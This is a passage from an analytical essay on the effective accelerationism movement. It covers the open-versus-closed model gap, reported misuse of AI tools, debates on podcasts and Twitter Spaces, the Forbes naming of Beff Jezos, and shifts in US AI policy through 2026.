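Open models now trail closed ones by far less than three years. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open models' scores on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

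The gap between open-weight and frontier models looks wider for hacking skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI tested a newer open model and estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

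These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be training on the public questions, deliberately or not. The figures also exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released.

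So the high barrier to entry that Grimes wanted for "god-like powers" now lasts for months. Amjad and Bayeslord got much of the spread they hoped for, though AISI sees the remaining gap as useful because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Bayeslord worried about this kind of unequal access, but here it favors defenders. Whether it helps depends on whether companies give defenders access first and how many defenders use the time.

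Open release also has benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours openness, describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal. According to AISI, some safety research requires access to a model's weights. That is a good argument for Bayeslord, who wanted more interpretability work.

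The evidence of misuse is clearest for images. The IWF, a charity, reported in *Harm without limits* (2026) that it found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These totals cover material from any AI tool, including closed ones, but only what analysts found. Offenders also trade customized models that run offline, where no hosting company can switch them off.

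In the Space, both sides had treated image generators as safe. Amjad cited Stable Diffusion as proof that open release works, and Grimes contrasted language models with "making pretty pictures". Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and the IWF published its first report on AI-generated child abuse imagery 14 months later, in October 2023. Grimes was right about the delay, though she worried about the wrong technology. Bayeslord's argument is weak here, because giving everyone the same image generator does not protect a child whose photograph an offender has used.

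The evidence from hacking is more mixed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a 2026 campaign in which one attacker went after more than 460 targets, partly with an AI agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent's attempts failed, and the attacker carried out the confirmed break-ins manually. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this attacker used the company's online service, so the case provides little evidence about downloaded models. It gives some support for controls on closed models, since OpenAI's systems refused some requests and disabled an account that the company linked to the campaign.

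Keeping models closed doesn't prevent all misuse, though. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, concluded in 2026 that open models speed up expert hackers but can't yet run a whole campaign by themselves. It also described a lone hacker who used one closed model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI against at least 14 companies.

Much of the remaining evidence is about opportunities for misuse. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reported that two security firms spent 293 days studying open models on computers outside the big platforms' controls and found thousands that criminals could take over. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that people had retuned many open models for harmful tasks or to remove their safeguards. Developers are trying to make this harder, but the *International AI Safety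 Report 2026* lists how well their methods work in practice as a gap in the evidence.

This is enough to reject Amjad's suggestion that the fears about release were cynical or foolish. It can't settle whether open weights have done more harm than good overall, because nobody has weighed the benefits to cassava farmers against the harm to abused children, and it would be hard to know how. It also can't rule out a much worse harm from a more capable model later, which is what Grimes feared most.

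### Arguments outside the Grimes Space

Beff told Grimes that tweets could never do justice to a subtle debate, and that long audio was the place for nuance. Some listeners had a different experience. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person who had heard Beff and others in Spaces described them as more or less worshipping entropy. This listener said that when somebody objected that what the universe does isn't automatically good, they replied that it was pointless to fight the universe. The account is one hostile listener's memory, but it is a rare description of how speakers handled that objection in an unrecorded Space. Their reply didn't answer the objection, because being unable to defeat something doesn't oblige a person to join it.

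One commenter on the forum found e/acc's arguments unusually bad and wanted effective altruists to ignore them. Another answered that well-known technology executives were starting to adopt the label, and that newcomers would hear only one side if effective altruists stayed silent. Grimes had raised the same dilemma with the hosts when she warned them about publicizing their opponent Yudkowsky.

Shortly before the Grimes Space, the hosts faced a prepared opponent, the AI entrepreneur and podcaster Nathan Labenz, on the podcast Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. Labenz joined Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero to question them for more than two hours. They discussed the case for AI safety, then "upgrading civilizational infrastructure", which was Bayeslord's remedy in the Andreessen Space, and then whether society would botch AI as it had botched nuclear power.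 They also discussed whether people are now where the Neanderthals were before modern humans arrived. That comparison counts against the hosts' faith in adaptation, because the Neanderthals died out despite having plenty of small groups trying different things.

Bayeslord sent Grimes a clip from a podcast, probably this one, on the day of their Space. She said it was excellent and matched everything she had been saying, and that she would never have guessed from the hosts' tweets that they thought this.

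In a better-known debate in early 2024, after Forbes had identified Beff as Verdon, he faced Connor Leahy on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Leahy ran the AI safety company Conjecture and wanted much stricter control of AI. He argued that a society has to set limits on competition, which challenges the core of Beff's case for variance. Markets rely on such limits, since a company that could burn down its rivals' factories would have little reason to make a better product.

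The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter and firmly favors caution, took detailed notes and thought Verdon came across better in the debate than on Twitter. He found Verdon civil and often reasonable. Verdon even conceded at one point that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake, a real retreat from the "will of the universe". But Mowshowitz also thought Verdon kept moving between modest claims and much stronger ones, which made it hard to tell which he would stand by.

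Jezos then returned to his old persona on Twitter and accused Leahy of having called for violence. Mowshowitz checked the transcript and found that Leahy had made the ordinary point that laws ultimately depend on a state able to enforce them.

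## How far the Spaces spread the movement

Beff told Grimes that Twitter Spaces was "where e/acc was born", which is probably true. The Spaces seem to have produced the founders' friendship and their doctrine, but most of the people who took up the name came across it through memes, newsletters and podcasts. ChatGPT, which came out six months after the launch, gave them a reason to care.

No listener count has turned up for any of the Spaces, not even the two with famous guests. The only numbers come from Bayeslord, who recalled five to twenty people in the early ones. In the February 2024 Space that AlphaGrowth transcribed, Verdon hoped for a bigger audience than usual but didn't say what was usual. According to the transcript at diyhpl.us, Grimes said in her Space that she wasn't posting the conversation, because she wanted it to happen long before an average music fan saw it.

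Some of the discussion later reached people in print. Nadia Asparouhova quoted both March 2023 Spaces in The New Atlantis, and Roose quoted one in the New York Times. These articles surely had more readers than the early sessions had live listeners.

### The hosts' explanation

Bayeslord's main explanation for e/acc's spread was that people in tech already held these beliefs and lacked a name for them. Bayeslord told Grimes that e/acc had found "product-market fit" because so many people wanted permission to be optimistic. Amjad's experience fits this. He kept seeing Beff in his Twitter mentions, and people kept answering his posts with "oh that's e/acc". When he read the group's writing, it explained the world in ways he already understood. Grimes also thought people were letting out optimism they had felt unable to express since 2015 or 2016.

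But the beliefs already had names. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new science of progress, which led to the progress studies movement. E/acc added an enemy and a five-character tag that fits in a display name. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the design theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, who says such labels appeal to people in tech because they let their users present themselves as doing good and as sharing an opponent. She also quotes a Twitter user who more rudely called the labels "pronouns for tech people".

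Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc was a balm for researchers earning obscene amounts of money to automate other people's jobs. Beff might not have disputed that e/acc made them feel better, since he had set out to make engineers feel like heroes, but the two men differ over whether the engineers deserve to feel that way.

Bayeslord also thought that writing so little had helped, and said in the Andreessen Space, also transcribed at diyhpl.us, that it had reduced the "attack surface area". Unrecorded Spaces would have had the same effect, because they left critics no text to quote. Amjad, by contrast, thought AI safety people had succeeded by writing so much that newcomers who got through it could think only in their terms. Both could be right, because someone choosing a career will want to read more than someone deciding whether to add a tag to a profile.

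Because e/acc was vague, though, anyone who counts the people using the label will overestimate how many accept the doctrine in the *Notes*. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven offshoots by late 2023. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that e/acc meant more progress would pay for fixing the harms of progress. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, told him it meant that people building AI were carrying out the thermodynamic will of the universe.

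Beff put more weight on design. In 2024 he said that the second blog post "went somewhat viral", after which he and Bayeslord "pumped the gas on the memes". His online character was part of the design, and Deana reports in the newsletter column *Malware* that he described its intensity as "what gets algorithmically amplified". With only one case, it's hard to tell good design from luck. In March 2023, Amjad called e/acc "still kind of a nerdy thing", with no meme as potent as the one about AI killing everyone, and Bayeslord fully agreed.

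### From profile tags to a manifesto

Andreessen's support is easier to date than any other part of the movement's spread. On 11 March 2023, about eight days after his own Space, he recommended the hosts' appearance on Moment of Zen to his Twitter followers, praising its "superb quality". On 28 July, Business Insider profiled e/acc as an obscure theory he had embraced. In early September, The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles.

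On 16 October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which has a section on the techno-capital machine and lists Beff Jezos among its patron saints. Fortune (2023) called it an effective-accelerationist manifesto, and Mother Jones described it as the culmination of a worldview that began with "a few anonymous Twitter accounts".

The manifesto shows that the hosts had reached Marc Andreessen, a powerful investor, but it's much weaker evidence that they had changed his mind. He had published "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, two years before e/acc had a name, and he came to the March Space with his case for growth already worked out. The hosts may have given him a label and some allies, but even the term "techno-capital" came from Nick Land, whose ideas he already knew.

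Adding a tag to a profile also takes little commitment. By January 2024, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) was saying that Andreessen had e/acc in his bio "at one time". Elon Musk, whom Beff had held up as a model, told the movement's fans to be careful with "this stuff".

Asparouhova accepts that e/acc came out of the Spaces, but she attributes its wider appeal to the mood in the tech industry, where people had faced years of public criticism and, after ChatGPT, saw their own leaders begin to voice worries about AI. In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In early 2022, few people outside a small subculture had been trying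 to slow AI down, so a movement against slowing down had little to oppose.

The timing fits her account. Business Insider's profile came fourteen months after the launch but only eight months after ChatGPT. Slow growth by word of mouth could have produced the same dates, so it also matters how people say they found the movement. Pandey told Dodds that he first came across e/acc in May or June and that its ethical system appealed to him. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates, went looking for an ally with conferences or a foundation, but found memes and blog posts. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, noticed the tag on more and more profiles. None of their published accounts mentions a Space. These are only a few people whom journalists happened to interview, but if the Spaces had been the main way people found e/acc, at least one of them might have mentioned one.

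The Spaces could still have mattered by reaching a few people with large followings. Andreessen is the best example, and the hosts may have won over other founders in untranscribed sessions. But most of the people who followed Andreessen's lead would have come across e/acc through a tag or a post.

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Many e/acc supporters decided that doomers had staged a coup. Andreessen posted "e/acc", which Lichtenberg (2023) interpreted as "I told you so". A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that extinction risk had played little part in the decision, but the episode publicized e/acc anyway. The same month, hundreds of people went to an e/acc club night that Verdon's company helped to sponsor, under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". Grimes DJed, although she said she deeply disagreed with the movement and was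 playing in "enemy territory".

Grimes had warned the hosts that powerful people were watching. In December 2023, nineteen months after the launch, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo mentioned the movement at the Reagan National Defense Forum. She described a view in Silicon Valley of "move fast and break things" and "effective acceleration", and said, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous." She got the movement's name slightly wrong and paired it with an old Facebook motto. The quotation comes from *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, a hostile article in The National Interest that argues she should leave engineers alone.

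### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023, Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon was behind the Beff Jezos account. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon speaking and found that the voices matched. The comparison was possible because Verdon had done so much of his campaigning aloud. Forbes said that naming him was in the public interest.

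Pirate Wires (2023), a publication friendly to the tech industry, attacked Forbes's decision to name Verdon the next day. Citing emails from the Forbes reporter Emily Baker-White, it reported that she and her editors had discussed naming him and settled on public interest as the reason. Pirate Wires objected that Verdon had very little power, with an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers on an anonymous account. It also said that he had given Forbes an interview under "extreme emotional duress", that the article had unfairly hinted at a link to white supremacy, and that its real targets were Tan and Andreessen. These objections rested on a defence of anonymity, which has a long history in political argument.

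The complaint about power is only partly convincing. Verdon held no office and ran a small company, but one of the best-known investors in technology had just called him a patron saint, and a cabinet secretary was warning against his movement by name. There was also good reason to name him because he was arguing against controls on AI hardware while building a company to sell it, and readers couldn't see that financial interest.

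The defence of anonymity is stronger. Engineers had used anonymous accounts because they feared trouble at work, and some probably read the Forbes article as a warning. Readers could also have judged Verdon's arguments about thermodynamics or central planning without knowing who he was. A reporter could perhaps have disclosed the hardware company without naming him, but the field was so small that people would soon have identified him.

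The day after the article, Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name. On 4 December Extropic (2023) announced a $14.1 million seed round in the persona's style, calling it a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine". The investment firm Kindred Ventures led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023). Four days later Verdon gave his side of the story on a podcast, Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). Bayeslord and Labenz, Verdon's opponent from March, also took part. The interview with Fridman followed at the end of the month.

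The publicity seems to have helped the movement. Pirate Wires had put Beff Jezos's following at 50,000, and Santiago Cortés gave 67,100 soon after Jezos was publicly identified. If both figures were accurate when published, his following had grown by about a third in a short time, though the lower figure may have been a loose guess. In a February 2024 Space, he said that strangers in San Francisco recognized him fairly often and that this was becoming a drawback.

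### After the 2024 election

When Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, several people in tech expected the government to adopt much of what e/acc wanted. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism in his reaction. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape, and venture capitalists hoped for easier mergers.

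Verdon was still making his own case in December 2024, when Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) introduced an interview with him with the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". He had explained the reasoning behind this idea in the February Space. He argued that if only governments and large companies have powerful AI, they can use it to steer what people believe, so people need AI of their own that nobody else controls. He opposed any rule that would make owners register GPUs like guns.

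At first the optimists got much of what they wanted. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and that July the White House published a plan that promised less regulation and encouraged open-weight models.

The policy changed in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department, Raimondo's former department, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes these changes and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

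In July, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that accelerationists had brought this on themselves, comparing them to people who had methodically shot off their own toes. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein had made a related prediction in October 2023, that the contempt in this kind of futurism would turn people against growth (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*).

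The charge fits Andreessen, who backed Trump, better than it fits e/acc as a whole. In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, the movement's supporters split about evenly between left and right. "Decel" is also a strong word for an administration that had spent its first year removing rules, and the Anthropic models were unavailable for less than three weeks. Still, an official had ordered a company to withdraw finished models from its customers, which went further than the licences to train models that Bayeslord was worrying about in March 2023.

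The department could do this because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls. No order could have recalled weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. Beff had told Andreessen that open-source software was "robust against top-down authoritarian control", and the June withdrawal is a fair example of what he meant.
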